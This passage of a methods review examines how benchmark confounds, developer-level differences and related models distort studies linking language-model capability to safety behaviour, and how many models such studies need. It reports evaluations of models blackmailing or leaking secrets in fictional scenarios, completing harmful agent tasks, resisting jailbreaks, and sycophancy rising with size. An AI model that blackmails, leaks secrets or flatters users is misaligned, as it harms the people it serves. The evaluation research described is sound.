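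Leaked questions from the safety test itself can make a model look safer than it is. This lowers the pooled slope if the model is capable and raises it if the model is weak.

### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without training it on any of the benchmark's questions. For instance, training on thousands of other multiple-choice questions gives the model practice at multiple-choice exams. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't consider it cheating, but they argue that it makes comparisons between model families unreliable.

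They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and separated those trained before November 2023 from those trained later. Around that time, developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = α · max(0, log(compute) − *c*) + θ · *N* + *r*

*r* is the score for guessing, *c* is the point where scores begin to rise above *r*, and α is how fast they then rise. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

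Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and tested it again. For MMLU, the data were about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant. After fine-tuning, models' positions in the GSM8K ranking changed by 7.7 places on average, and one model's changed by 21.

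Fine-tuning could erase a real difference in ability, because hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may teach mathematics as well as the format of the test. For MMLU, another experiment largely addresses this concern. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored the same questions without listing the options, by checking which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared without any fine-tuning. When they turned two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, into multiple-choice tests, a similar advantage appeared where there had been none. So the newer models were mostly better at multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more. GSM8K has no equivalent check, so real differences in mathematical ability remain possible.

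This affects observational scaling because its capability scores come from benchmarks like these. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task may be the main source of the differences in compute efficiency that Ruan and colleagues describe. Before the correction, Qwen 1.5 looked far better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and every Pythia model scored at chance. After it, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

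Like contamination, training on the test task shifts a whole family to the right along the capability axis. It distorts the pooled trend most when it coincides with safety training. Suppose two families are equally capable, but the newer one has had more training on the test task and more safety training. It scores higher on capability and behaves more safely, so the pooled line shows unsafe behaviour falling as capability rises, although capability made no difference. If the family that trained most on the test task was already the most capable, its inflated scores instead spread the families further apart on the horizontal axis and flatten the slope.

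Too little practice can also hide the trend inside a family, because MMLU scores can't separate the Pythia models if they all score at chance. Equal practice reveals the differences. After the older models trained on 64,000 examples, compute accounted for 95% of the variation in their MMLU scores, up from 63%.

The sensible way to apply the correction in a safety study is to fine-tune a copy of each model, then measure capability on the copy and behaviour on the original, because the extra training could change that behaviour. This requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, and suitable training data, which may not exist for every benchmark.

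The choice of fine-tuning data also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on different sets of 1,000 examples, and its score on a set of competition problems varied by more than 16 points. They propose a version that needs only one example with a known answer. The model learns from that example, then trains on the benchmark's own questions, with its most common answer to each treated as correct. The results barely changed with the choice of example, and models did about equally well on benchmark questions left out of the training.

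Wang and Heckel applied this correction to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. An average gap of 27 points almost disappeared. The version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept its lead, so the correction does not remove every difference between models.

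## Which analyses keep the differences between families visible?

An analysis keeps the differences between families visible if its formula gives each family its own term, so that the effects of a developer's choices aren't mistaken for effects of capability. In the simplest version, families differ only in their starting level. Richer versions let them differ in slope or in several skills at once, but need more models per family. None of these formulas can show why the families differ.

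### A separate intercept for each family

The simplest formula is a set of parallel lines:

behaviour = *a*_f + *b* · capability + error

Each family *f* has its own intercept *a*_f, and all families share the slope *b*. In the three-family example, where the pooled slope was −3.2, this formula recovers the true within-family slope of 4, with intercepts of 26, 8 and −10. For the third family's middle model, whose capability is 6, it gives the correct rate of −10 + 4 × 6 = 14%.

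An intercept is the predicted rate at zero capability, where there are no models, so a value of −10% is not a problem. Comparing the families at a capability near the middle of the data is more useful. At a capability of 4, the three lines predict rates of 42%, 24% and 6%, a spread that the pooled line does not show.

Fitting these intercepts gives the same slope as subtracting each family's averages from its models' scores and rates. Anything that affects all sizes of a family equally, such as a shared release date or chat template, therefore doesn't change the slope, even if nobody measured it.

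The formula needs an intercept for each family. A family with a single model can't help estimate the slope, because its intercept can always be set to fit that model exactly. The formula is also little help in predicting a new developer's model, because the new family's intercept is unknown. With a capability of 4, that model might have a rate of 42%, 24%, 6% or something else. Testing one model from the new family helps a lot. If it has a capability of 3 and a rate of 20%, the family's intercept is 8, and the forecast for a larger sibling with a capability of 5 is 28%, assuming the new family's slope is also 4.

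A researcher can drop that assumption by replacing *b* with a separate slope *b*_f for each family, but can't tell whether a family's slope is real or noise if the family has only two sizes.

Whether the families' trend lines look parallel also depends on the scale. Two families can have the same slope in log-odds but very different slopes in percentage points. Log-odds are the better scale for rates near 0 or 100%.

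### Random intercepts and slopes

A mixed-effects model is a compromise between one line for everybody and an unrelated line for each family:

behaviour = (β₀ + *u*_f) + (β₁ + *v*_f) · capability + error

Here β₀ and β₁ describe the average family, and *u*_f and *v*_f are one family's departures from that average. The model treats them as random draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates how wide the curves are. A family's estimate stays close to the average when it has little data and moves towards the line fitted to that family alone as more model sizes are added. For a new developer, the best guess is the average line, and the widths of the bell curves show how far off it could be.

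Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, used such a model to study language skills. Their benchmark has more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. Most open models do better on the translations, and the researchers wanted to know whether this English advantage shrinks as models grow. They used only questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics and physics, so that missing local knowledge would not affect the result. Their formula is:

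log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + *u*_f + language + question + (β₁ + *v*_f) log(size) + β₂*c* + β₃*c* log(size)

The variable *c* is 1 for a question in its original language and 0 for the English version. The random intercepts for language and question allow for some languages and questions being harder than others. A positive β₃ would mean that the English advantage shrinks with size.

Accuracy rose with size in all six families, but at different rates. The slope for Google's Gemma was 0.567, about seven times the 0.079 of Apertus, an open Swiss family. Four of the six families had only two sizes, so their slopes are rough estimates. The estimate of β₃ was 0.079 (interval −0.214 to 0.447), and Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the gap narrows.

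The published accuracies for individual models look more consistent than that. The table shows how many points higher each model scored in English on the same kind of question.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | English advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 8, 32 | 16.5, 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 16.3, 10.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 8, 14, 32 | 9.6, 8.7, 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 9.2, 6.2, 4.0 |
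| Apertus | 8, 70 | 9.2, 9.2 |

The advantage shrinks in four families and stays the same in the fifth. The regression may differ from this pattern because it also included much smaller models, down to 0.27 billion parameters. Models that guess in both languages have no English advantage to lose, so including them could cancel out the narrowing among larger models. The formula also lets families differ in overall accuracy and in how fast it grows, but not in the English advantage or in how that changes with size. Family terms only reveal differences in the quantities they are attached to, so a study of whether refusals change with capability needs a family slope for refusals, not just one for general accuracy.

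### When a random intercept misleads

A random intercept relies on the assumption that a family's departure from the average is unrelated to its capability. This assumption often fails in safety research. If the developers of the most capable models also do the most safety training, their families have both high capability and low intercepts. The estimated effect of capability then includes part of the difference between developers.

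For families of equal size, we can calculate how much. With *W* and *B* for the within-family and between-family sums, as in the slope identity, the estimated slope is:

slope = (*W*_xy + ψ*B*_xy) / (*W*_xx + ψ*B*_xx), where ψ = σ² / (σ² + *n*τ²)

σ² is the variance of the noise in individual models' behaviour, τ² is the variance of the family intercepts, and *n* is the number of models per family. If the families' intercepts don't differ at all, ψ is 1 and the result is the pooled slope. If there is no noise, ψ is 0 and the result is the within-family slope.

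In the three-family example, the sums are *W*_xy = 24, *W*_xx = 6, *B*_xy = −120 and *B*_xx = 24. All nine models lie exactly on their families' lines, so ψ is 0 and the slope is 4. If noise in the measurements raised ψ to 0.2 without changing the four sums, the slope would be (24 − 24) / (6 + 4.8) = 0, and capability would seem to make no difference. With ψ = 0.05, the slope would be 2.5. A random intercept therefore reduces the bias from pooling without removing it, and works worst when there are few models per family and the behaviour is noisy.

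The remedy is to add each family's average capability as a second predictor, which econometricians call the Mundlak device:

behaviour = β₀ + β_W · (capability − family average) + β_B · family average + *u*_f + error

The within-family slope is now β_W and the between-family slope is β_B. In the example, the fit gives β₀ = 44, β_W = 4 and β_B = −5. The third family's weakest model has a capability of 5 and its family average is 6, so the formula gives 44 + 4 × (5 − 6) − 5 × 6 = 10%, which is right.

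Some researchers enter raw capability in the regression instead of its distance from the family average. The coefficient on the family average is then −9, which is the between-family slope minus the within-family slope and is easily mistaken for the between-family slope itself.

Adding the term requires estimating only one extra number, so there is little reason to leave it out of a pooled study. But the between-family slope is estimated from only one data point per family, however many models each family contains. The slope also depends on which model sizes a developer chose to release, because an extra small model lowers the family's average without changing the training recipe.

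Romanou and colleagues did not include a family average, so their slope for size could mix the two trends. The mixing is probably slight, because each model answered so many questions that the noise is small compared with the differences between families. Their formula also has no term for the individual model, which is a bigger concern. It treats one model's answers as independent after accounting for family, size, language and question, which tends to make the intervals too narrow.

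### Shared skills with family-specific efficiency

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) applies family intercepts to capability itself. Ruan and colleagues' method needs a large model's benchmark scores before it can predict anything else about the model. Sloth, short for Skills Scaling Laws, predicts those scores before anyone has trained the model, provided that at least one smaller model in its family exists.

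Each model has a few hidden skills, and each skill depends on the number of parameters *s* and training tokens *t*:

skill *k* = α_fk + β_k1 log(*s*) + β_k2 log(*t*) + β_k3 log(*s*) log(*t*)

benchmark score = γ + (1 − γ) · σ(weighted sum of skills + *b*)

γ is the score for guessing. Only the intercepts α_fk differ between families, and they represent how efficiently a family turns size and data into each skill. Maia Polo and colleagues say that these intercepts absorb everything specific to a family, such as data quality and post-training. They treat the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model as separate families for this reason.

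Sharing the slopes greatly reduces the amount of data needed. With three skills, 12 benchmarks and 30 families, the formula has 159 numbers to estimate. Giving every family its own intercept on every benchmark would mean estimating 396 numbers, even with a simpler formula based on compute alone.

The assumption of equal slopes looks doubtful, because ten times the compute raised PC-1 four times as much for Llama 2 as for OPT. The last term in the skill formula can explain some of this difference, since it allows extra parameters to help more when a model is trained on more text. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that scores on two hard benchmarks hardly rise with size in the Pythia family, which was trained on relatively little text, but rise steeply in Qwen2, which was trained on much more.

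Sloth was tested on one model family at a time. Each fit left out all but the smallest model of the test family, and Sloth then predicted the scores of that family's larger models. When the test family was a base family, the fit also left out its instruction-tuned relatives, and vice versa. On the older of two public leaderboards, the three-skill version's average error was below 10 percentage points for most families. Sloth generally did as well as or better than a version that fitted each benchmark separately, and it often beat formulas based on compute.

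It also often beat an adaptation of Ruan and colleagues' method that predicted the principal components from compute. That adaptation tended to underestimate the performance of larger models, but the original method wasn't designed for this use. When both methods could use Llama 3 70B's actual benchmark scores, they predicted its results on coding and emotional intelligence about equally well.

For a safety study, Sloth could predict the capability of a developer's next model, and a within-family line could then convert that prediction into a forecast of behaviour. The errors of the two steps would add up. Small samples are a problem here too. Maia Polo and colleagues had to remove the family intercepts to avoid overfitting when they predicted results on AgentBench, because few models had been tested on it.

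### Random skills and prediction intervals

Cai and colleagues kept Sloth's formula for skills but made the family intercepts random:

(α_f1, …, α_fK) ~ Normal(0, Σ)

The matrix Σ describes how strengths in different skills correlate across families. The researchers tied each of four skills to one benchmark to make the skills easy to interpret: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense and BIG-Bench Hard for logic. Families that were unusually good at logic for their size and data tended to be good at mathematics and common sense too, with correlations above 0.5. One strong result from a new family therefore raises the forecast for its other skills.

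The main practical gain is a prediction interval. To calculate one, the researchers drew many plausible values for the formula's coefficients and the family's strengths, added the usual scatter in benchmark scores, and took the middle 95% of the predicted scores. To test the intervals, they left models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B out of the fit but included smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the intervals contained the true score. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR were wide because scores on these benchmarks don't rise steadily with size. Their width came mainly from this scatter, so more models would not narrow them much.

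Making the intercepts random brings back the problem described above. The formula has no family-average term and assumes that a family's efficiency is unrelated to its size and training data, but newer families tend to have both more training data and better recipes. In the fit, mathematics depends more on tokens (a coefficient of 0.77) than on parameters (0.43), and Cai and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants mathematical skill should spend more of the budget on tokens.

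Some of that 0.77 may reflect better recipes instead of more text. All the Pythia models, for example, trained on the same number of tokens, so comparing them can't show the effect of more text. The sample has 285 models in 170 families, fewer than two per family on average, so much of the evidence about tokens has to come from comparing developers. A separate fixed intercept for each family, as in Sloth, would avoid this bias but discard the evidence from every family with only one model.

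Cai and colleagues leave family-specific slopes to future work and suggest that base and post-trained models might benefit differently from more parameters or data. Such differences would matter particularly to a safety researcher, since a developer's safety training may work better at some model sizes than at others.

### The base model as a common cause

Public leaderboards contain many models fine-tuned from the same base model. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin et al., 2025) uses more than 1,500 leaderboard models to study whether one capability causes another. A good base model improves several capabilities at once, so they would be correlated even if none affected the others. The paper therefore controls for the base model, which serves much the same purpose as a family intercept. It reports a causal chain from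 general problem-solving through instruction following to mathematical reasoning.

This conclusion needs much stronger assumptions than a forecast does. Benchmark scores must be linear combinations of a few hidden capabilities, and the capabilities must affect one another linearly and without loops. Most importantly, after controlling for the base model, no other factor can influence two capabilities at once.

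Fine-tuning data could easily violate that last assumption. Suppose some people fine-tune Llama 3 8B on a mixture of instructions and mathematics problems, and others use neither. The first group's models will be better at both following instructions and solving mathematics problems, although neither skill caused the other. The same could happen with a dataset that teaches refusal and honesty together. Controlling for the base model removes differences in pretraining but not differences in post-training, which probably matter most for propensities.

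### What only a controlled experiment can recover

Regression on public models can't separate causes that always occur together. If one developer does more safety training, releases later and uses cleaner data, that developer's intercept contains the sum of all three effects. Within a family, regression also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of changes the developer made to the training recipe for each size. Each public model usually comes from a single training run, so chance variation between runs can't be distinguished from an effect of size.

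Answering these questions needs a ladder, a set of models that differ in size but share one training recipe. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) reports on 255 models trained for this purpose, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. As compute grew, test behaviours linked to capability and influence became more likely, while those linked to adversarial risks did not. Differences between developers can't explain this result. But the largest budget was less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Llama 2 7B, and the models had no safety training, so the result is weak evidence about how assistants behave.

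A cheaper option is to take the base models of one public family and give them all the same post-training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Before any correction, sycophancy, measured as the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view, rose with size from 61% to 96%. False answers fell from 53% to 12%, and risky answers to questions about topics such as power-seeking stayed between 37% and 48%. The sycophancy trend matches the one in Ren and colleagues' pooled data, so differences between developers are unlikely to fully explain the pooled trend.

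Canale then trained a small add-on for each model and counted the examples needed to bring each problem below a fixed target:

compute needed = *a* · *N*^α

*N* is the number of parameters. An α below 1 means that the compute needed for correction grows more slowly than the model. The estimates of α were −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky answers. Each example takes compute in proportion to *N*, so a model ten times larger needed about a tenth as many examples to correct false answers and a third as many to correct risky ones. Sycophancy had increased the most with size, but correcting it did not clearly become harder. Its α was 0.89, an estimate too uncertain to classify.

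The result for false answers depends heavily on the target. Large models started much closer to the 10% target, so they had less to correct. When the target was instead to halve each model's error rate, α rose to 0.57 and its interval reached 1.

The experiment also shows that a single run can mislead. The only registered sycophancy run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples to reach the target than the runs on somewhat smaller models, which looked like a sharp rise in difficulty. Two further runs at that size, identical except for their random seeds, reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, as the smaller models had. Someone fitting a regression to released models would have had no second run to check.

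Canale warns that the Qwen2.5 sizes differ in architecture and pretraining settings, so even these trends are not effects of size alone. But the corrective training was identical by design, and the 67 main runs took only 68 hours of GPU time. Such an experiment is better than a larger regression for studying how a particular safety method works as models grow. Training a ladder of models from scratch is worth the much higher cost when the question is about pretraining itself and the behaviour already appears in small models. Neither approach can show how much developers' actual choices differ, which still requires models from many families.

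## How many models does a study need, and which ones?

A study that compares capability with a safety behaviour needs around 45 to 75 models to detect a moderate correlation reliably, and the models should come from as many developers as possible. Many published studies use 10 to 20. With so few, a convincing trend can appear by chance and disappear when researchers test more models.

Wang and colleagues saw this in their own audit of four safety benchmarks for AI agents. Two of the four were R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in agents' records, and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes. Among the first seven models, those best at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to complete more of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm. The rank correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off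 between two kinds of safety, but it was +0.02 once the sample grew to 18 models.

Among random sets of seven drawn from the 18 models, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what chance alone would produce. If two scores are unrelated, the standard error of their rank correlation is 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models. That is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.16 for 40. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), a study of 15 models, repeats the advice of Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten when checking whether benchmarks agree. With ten models, the standard error is 0.33, which is too large to detect a moderate correlation.

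Even with 18 models from eight developers, the correlation remained uncertain. It ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer was left out. Another early correlation, between MMLU scores and recognising harmless records, also weakened as models were added, from 0.85 for the first nine to 0.16 for 20.

Wang and colleagues tested too few models, and asking each one more questions would not have helped because the individual scores were already precise. When the researchers split each benchmark's questions into random halves, the models ranked almost identically on both halves, with corrected correlations of 0.99 for R-Judge and 0.96 for AgentHarm.

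### From 21 models to 40

The audit also measured misalignment by how often a model avoided blackmailing someone or leaking secrets in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. Each model's capability score was the average of its standardised results on MMLU and GPQA.

| Models | Number | Correlation with capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.44 | −0.85 to 0.09 |
| Added models | 19 | 0.07 | not given |
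| All models | 40 | −0.16 | −0.54 to 0.22 |

Someone who stopped at 21 models might have reported that capable models are more willing to blackmail. The larger panel supports that much less but doesn't rule it out, because its interval still includes −0.44. The change between the panels is also uncertain, so these data can't show that newer models follow a different trend.

For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation with capability rose instead, from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41. The interval for the larger panel (0.03 to 0.60) excludes zero, but it assumes the models are independent, which they are not.

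Six developers had at least four models each, enough to calculate a rough correlation inside each developer's range.

| Developer | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | −0.90 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 0.71 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0.59 | 0.64 | 8 |
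| Weighted average | −0.14 | 0.26 | |

The averages are fairly close to zero, but each has a standard error of about 0.2, so they don't rule out a moderate trend within developers in either column. The figures for individual developers are even less certain. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect correlation of 1 or −1 would occur by chance one time in twelve. The opposite signs for Anthropic and Mistral might reflect real differences in training, but there are too few models to tell.

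### Why related models count for less

Two models from the same developer usually share training data, staff and safety methods, and often a base model. If one is unusually easy to jailbreak, the other probably is too. The second model therefore adds less information than a model from another developer would.

Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting related observations as independent. *Extracting useful information about reversible evolutionary processes from irreversible evolutionary accumulation models* (2026) gives the example of two lineages that evolved along different pathways, one with eight living descendants and the other with one. Someone who counts the nine descendants as independent will conclude that the first pathway is about eight times as likely, although each pathway occurred only once.

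Language models' mistakes show the same dependence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture.

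Models from different companies may not be independent, however. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. On a second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a much smaller fact-checking experiment in which a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

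Models from different developers can be related through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the documented origins of four open releases, including Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Nemotron 3 Super from NVIDIA. Between 75% and 82% of the links led to models or datasets from outside the developer's organisation. In 28 links, one model started from another's weights, and in 350, something upstream, usually another model, had generated, filtered or altered the training data.

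Some of these links could directly affect safety behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B judged answers during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, and NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super with a reward model built on another Qwen3 model. Olmo and Nemotron may therefore have picked up some of Qwen's tendencies, even though all three come from different developers. There are probably more links than Adhikesaven and colleagues found, because they could count only those that developers had disclosed.

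### Measuring ancestry from a model's output

Models' output can reveal some of these relationships when the documentation does not. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They gave each model 128 short pieces of text to continue, sampled 32 continuations of each, and recorded the first four characters. For any two models:

similarity = Σ *P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ *P*₁² × Σ *P*₂²)

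distance = −log(similarity)

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of samples in which each model gave a particular continuation, and the sums run over all texts and continuations. Suppose there is one text with two possible continuations. One model's samples split 80–20 between them, a second model's split 60–40, and a third's split 10–90. The first and second models have a similarity of 0.94 and a distance of 0.06. The first and third have a similarity of 0.35 and a distance of 1.06.

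Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and a standard tree-building algorithm mostly grouped them into their known families. The method exactly reconstructed the documented family tree of five Mistral 7B descendants when it used mathematical texts. When it used computer code, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. The method uses about a tenth as many tokens as running MMLU.

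Distances between closed chat models are less reliable, because the developers' software adds hidden text to each prompt. The method also measures similarity, which can have causes other than shared ancestry. Some early GPT-3 models came out close to Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia, perhaps because all of them had trained on similar web text. Two models could also continue a mathematical text in similar ways despite very different safety training. The distances are therefore most useful for checking whether a study's conclusions change when the researcher groups models by similarity instead of by company.

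### The effective number of models

A standard formula from economics gives a rough idea of how much information related models lose. Suppose each developer supplies *m* models. Then:

effective number of models ≈ *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ_x · ρ_u)

ρ_x is the correlation between the capability scores of two models from the same developer. ρ_u is the same correlation for the residuals, the part of the behaviour that capability doesn't explain. The expression under the line is called the Moulton factor. As *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) explains, it is the ratio of a slope's true variance to the variance that the usual formula gives.

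For 40 models, four from each of ten developers, with ρ_x · ρ_u = 0.6, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. The 40 models therefore give about as much information as 14 independent ones. If the observed correlation is 0.4, the usual 95% interval is 0.10 to 0.63, which excludes zero. An effective sample of about 14 widens it to −0.16 to 0.76.

A product of 0.6 is rather pessimistic because it requires both correlations to be high, for example 0.77 each. The GPQA scores that Wang and colleagues list for 18 models imply a ρ_x of about 0.4. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in misalignment and 57% in resistance to jailbreaks. Using these as rough values of ρ_u gives a product between 0.14 and 0.23, so 40 models provide about as much information as 24 to 28 independent ones. The interval for a correlation of 0.4 would still reach down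 almost to zero.

The next table shows how many models a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% significance level. The last two columns assume four models per developer.

| True correlation | Independent models | ρ_x · ρ_u = 0.2 | ρ_x · ρ_u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 136 | 238 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 75 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 46 | 81 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 31 | 54 |

Adding developers helps more than adding models from developers already in the study. With ten developers and a product of 0.6, going from four models each to ten raises the effective number only from 14 to 16, and adding even more models from those developers could not raise it above 17. Twenty-five developers with four models each would give 36.

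If developers supply unequal numbers of models, *m* should be the size of the developer group that the average model belongs to. The audit's original 22 models averaged 2.4 per developer, but six came from OpenAI, so *m* should be about 3.4.

The two correlations multiply because shared residuals inflate the variance of the estimated slope only when capability is shared too. If every developer released models across the whole range of capability, a careless developer would raise the rate of bad behaviour at every level of capability without changing the slope. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) reports a simulation of 40 groups of ten in which ρ_u is 0.77. The true variance is 7.94 times what the usual formula gives for a predictor that is identical throughout each group, but only 0.23 times for one measured as the distance from the group's average.

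The formula also gives that small figure. Differences from a group's average add up to zero, so the average correlation between pairs of them is −1/(*m* − 1). Substituting this for ρ_x gives a factor of 1 − ρ_u. Relatedness between models therefore harms an estimate of the within-family slope much less than it harms a pooled correlation, at least if every developer's slope is about the same.

### Resampling by developer

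The formula uses ρ_x and ρ_u, which a researcher can estimate only roughly. A bootstrap by developer doesn't require these values. In a study with ten developers, a computer draws ten developers at random, allowing repeats. It then recalculates the correlation or slope using all the models from each developer drawn, counting them twice if the developer was drawn twice. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because each developer's models are always included or left out together, the interval accounts for the similarity between them.

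Wang and colleagues' strongest result was a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for capability. If these models were independent, the confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.9. When Wang and colleagues resampled the eight developers instead, the interval widened to 0.17 to 0.97. Resampling eight developers can produce only 6,435 combinations, so a computer can go through them all instead of drawing a random sample.

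With so few developers, the interval is unreliable. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) notes that methods based on groups can be biased when there are few groups. It mentions the cluster wild bootstrap as a partial remedy, which keeps every model and randomly flips the signs of each developer's residuals together. Leaving out one developer at a time is cruder, but it immediately shows whether the result depends on a single company.

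### Choosing models on a small budget

Few researchers can test 75 models on an expensive task. Ruan and colleagues looked for small sets that would give nearly the same curve as all 47 models in their fit. They used a rule from experimental design called V-optimality, which picks the set that minimises:

Tr(*S*ᵀ*S* (*S*_Mᵀ*S*_M)⁻¹)

*S* is the table of capability scores for all the models, and *S*_M contains only the chosen models' rows. Tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For a straight-line fit, the result is proportional to the expected squared error of the predictions, summed over all the models.

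With one capability score, the expression is the sum of the squared scores of all the models divided by the same sum for the chosen ones. Suppose five models score −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Choosing the two at the ends gives 10/8 = 1.25, and choosing −1 and 1 gives 10/2 = 5. The middle pair gives four times the squared error because noise easily tilts a line through two nearby points. With three scores, sets that spread out in all three directions give lower values.

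The calculation needs no results from the target task, so a researcher can do it before spending anything. Ruan and colleagues included or excluded whole families at a time, which left about two million combinations of their 21 families, and checked them all. They tested the method on mathematical word problems with and without chain-of-thought. The chosen sets predicted much better than random sets of the same size, and 12 models came close to the accuracy of all 47. These are the sets they recommended, with Llama 2 always included:

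| Budget | Models (billions of parameters) | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama 2 (7, 13, 70), Mixtral (8×7), Phi (1.5 and 2), MPT (7, 30) | 4 |
| 12 | Llama 2 (7, 13, 70), Llama 3 (8, 70), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3, 6.7, 33), Falcon (1, 7, 40, 180) | 3 |
| 20 | Llama 2 (7, 13, 70), Mixtral (8×7), Qwen (7, 14, 72), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3, 6.7, 33), CodeLlama (7, 13, 34, 70), MPT (7, 30), Falcon (1, 7, 40, 180) | 6 |

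(For Phi, the numbers are version names.) The lists are out of date, since they contain nothing newer than Llama 3 from April 2024. But the code is public, so anyone with a table of benchmark scores can run it on current models.

Zhang and colleagues, whose curves trace the highest score developers can expect from a given amount of compute, needed a different rule because they had thousands of candidates at very different costs. They divided the range of compute into bins and looked for the set that maximised:

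−(average uncertainty of the curve across the bins) + weight × Σ log(number of chosen models in each bin)

Because of the logarithm, the sum is larger when models are spread evenly across bins. A second model in a bin adds 0.69 to the sum, while an eleventh adds only 0.10. At each step, the algorithm adds the model that offers the most improvement relative to its parameter count, which is used to measure the resources needed to test it. Models making up about 20% of the total parameter count were enough to recover nearly the same curves, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR.

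These savings came from a huge pool of models, so they don't mean that ten models would be enough for a study of 50. 20% of the cost can also cover far more than 20% of the models if many of them are small.

Neither rule takes safety training into account. V-optimality uses capability scores, and the balanced method uses only compute and parameter count. The 12-model list covers a wide range of ability, but its models are all base models from just three developers. A set that covers the range can also be misleading if its strongest models all come from a developer that does a lot of safety training and its weakest from one that does little.

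A study therefore needs models from several developers at each level of capability. In the audit, three models had capability scores close to 0.8, but OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. A study with only one of these models near the top of its capability range could have found almost any trend, depending on which one it included.

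A researcher can adapt either method by grouping the candidate models by developer, release date and type of post-training, then applying its selection rule with a minimum number from each group. A quick test of how often each model refuses dangerous requests could also help to group them. If refusal is the behaviour under study, this test should not be used, since choosing models by their results would bias the trend.

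### A plan for studying one behaviour

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether more capable chat models are more sycophantic. The researcher could ask each model 400 factual questions with short, definite answers, first neutrally and then in a new conversation where the user suggests a particular wrong answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to the user's answer. Leaving out questions the model first got wrong avoids counting ignorance as sycophancy. Weak models will get mostly the easy questions right, so the researcher should also calculate the rate on questions that nearly every model can answer.

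A good target is 48 models, with three sizes from each of 16 developers. If ρ_x · ρ_u is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 34 independent models, which is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.46. The models should be post-trained versions released within about 18 months of one another, and each third of the capability range should include at least five developers. A model that one company fine-tuned from another's base model should be grouped with the base model.

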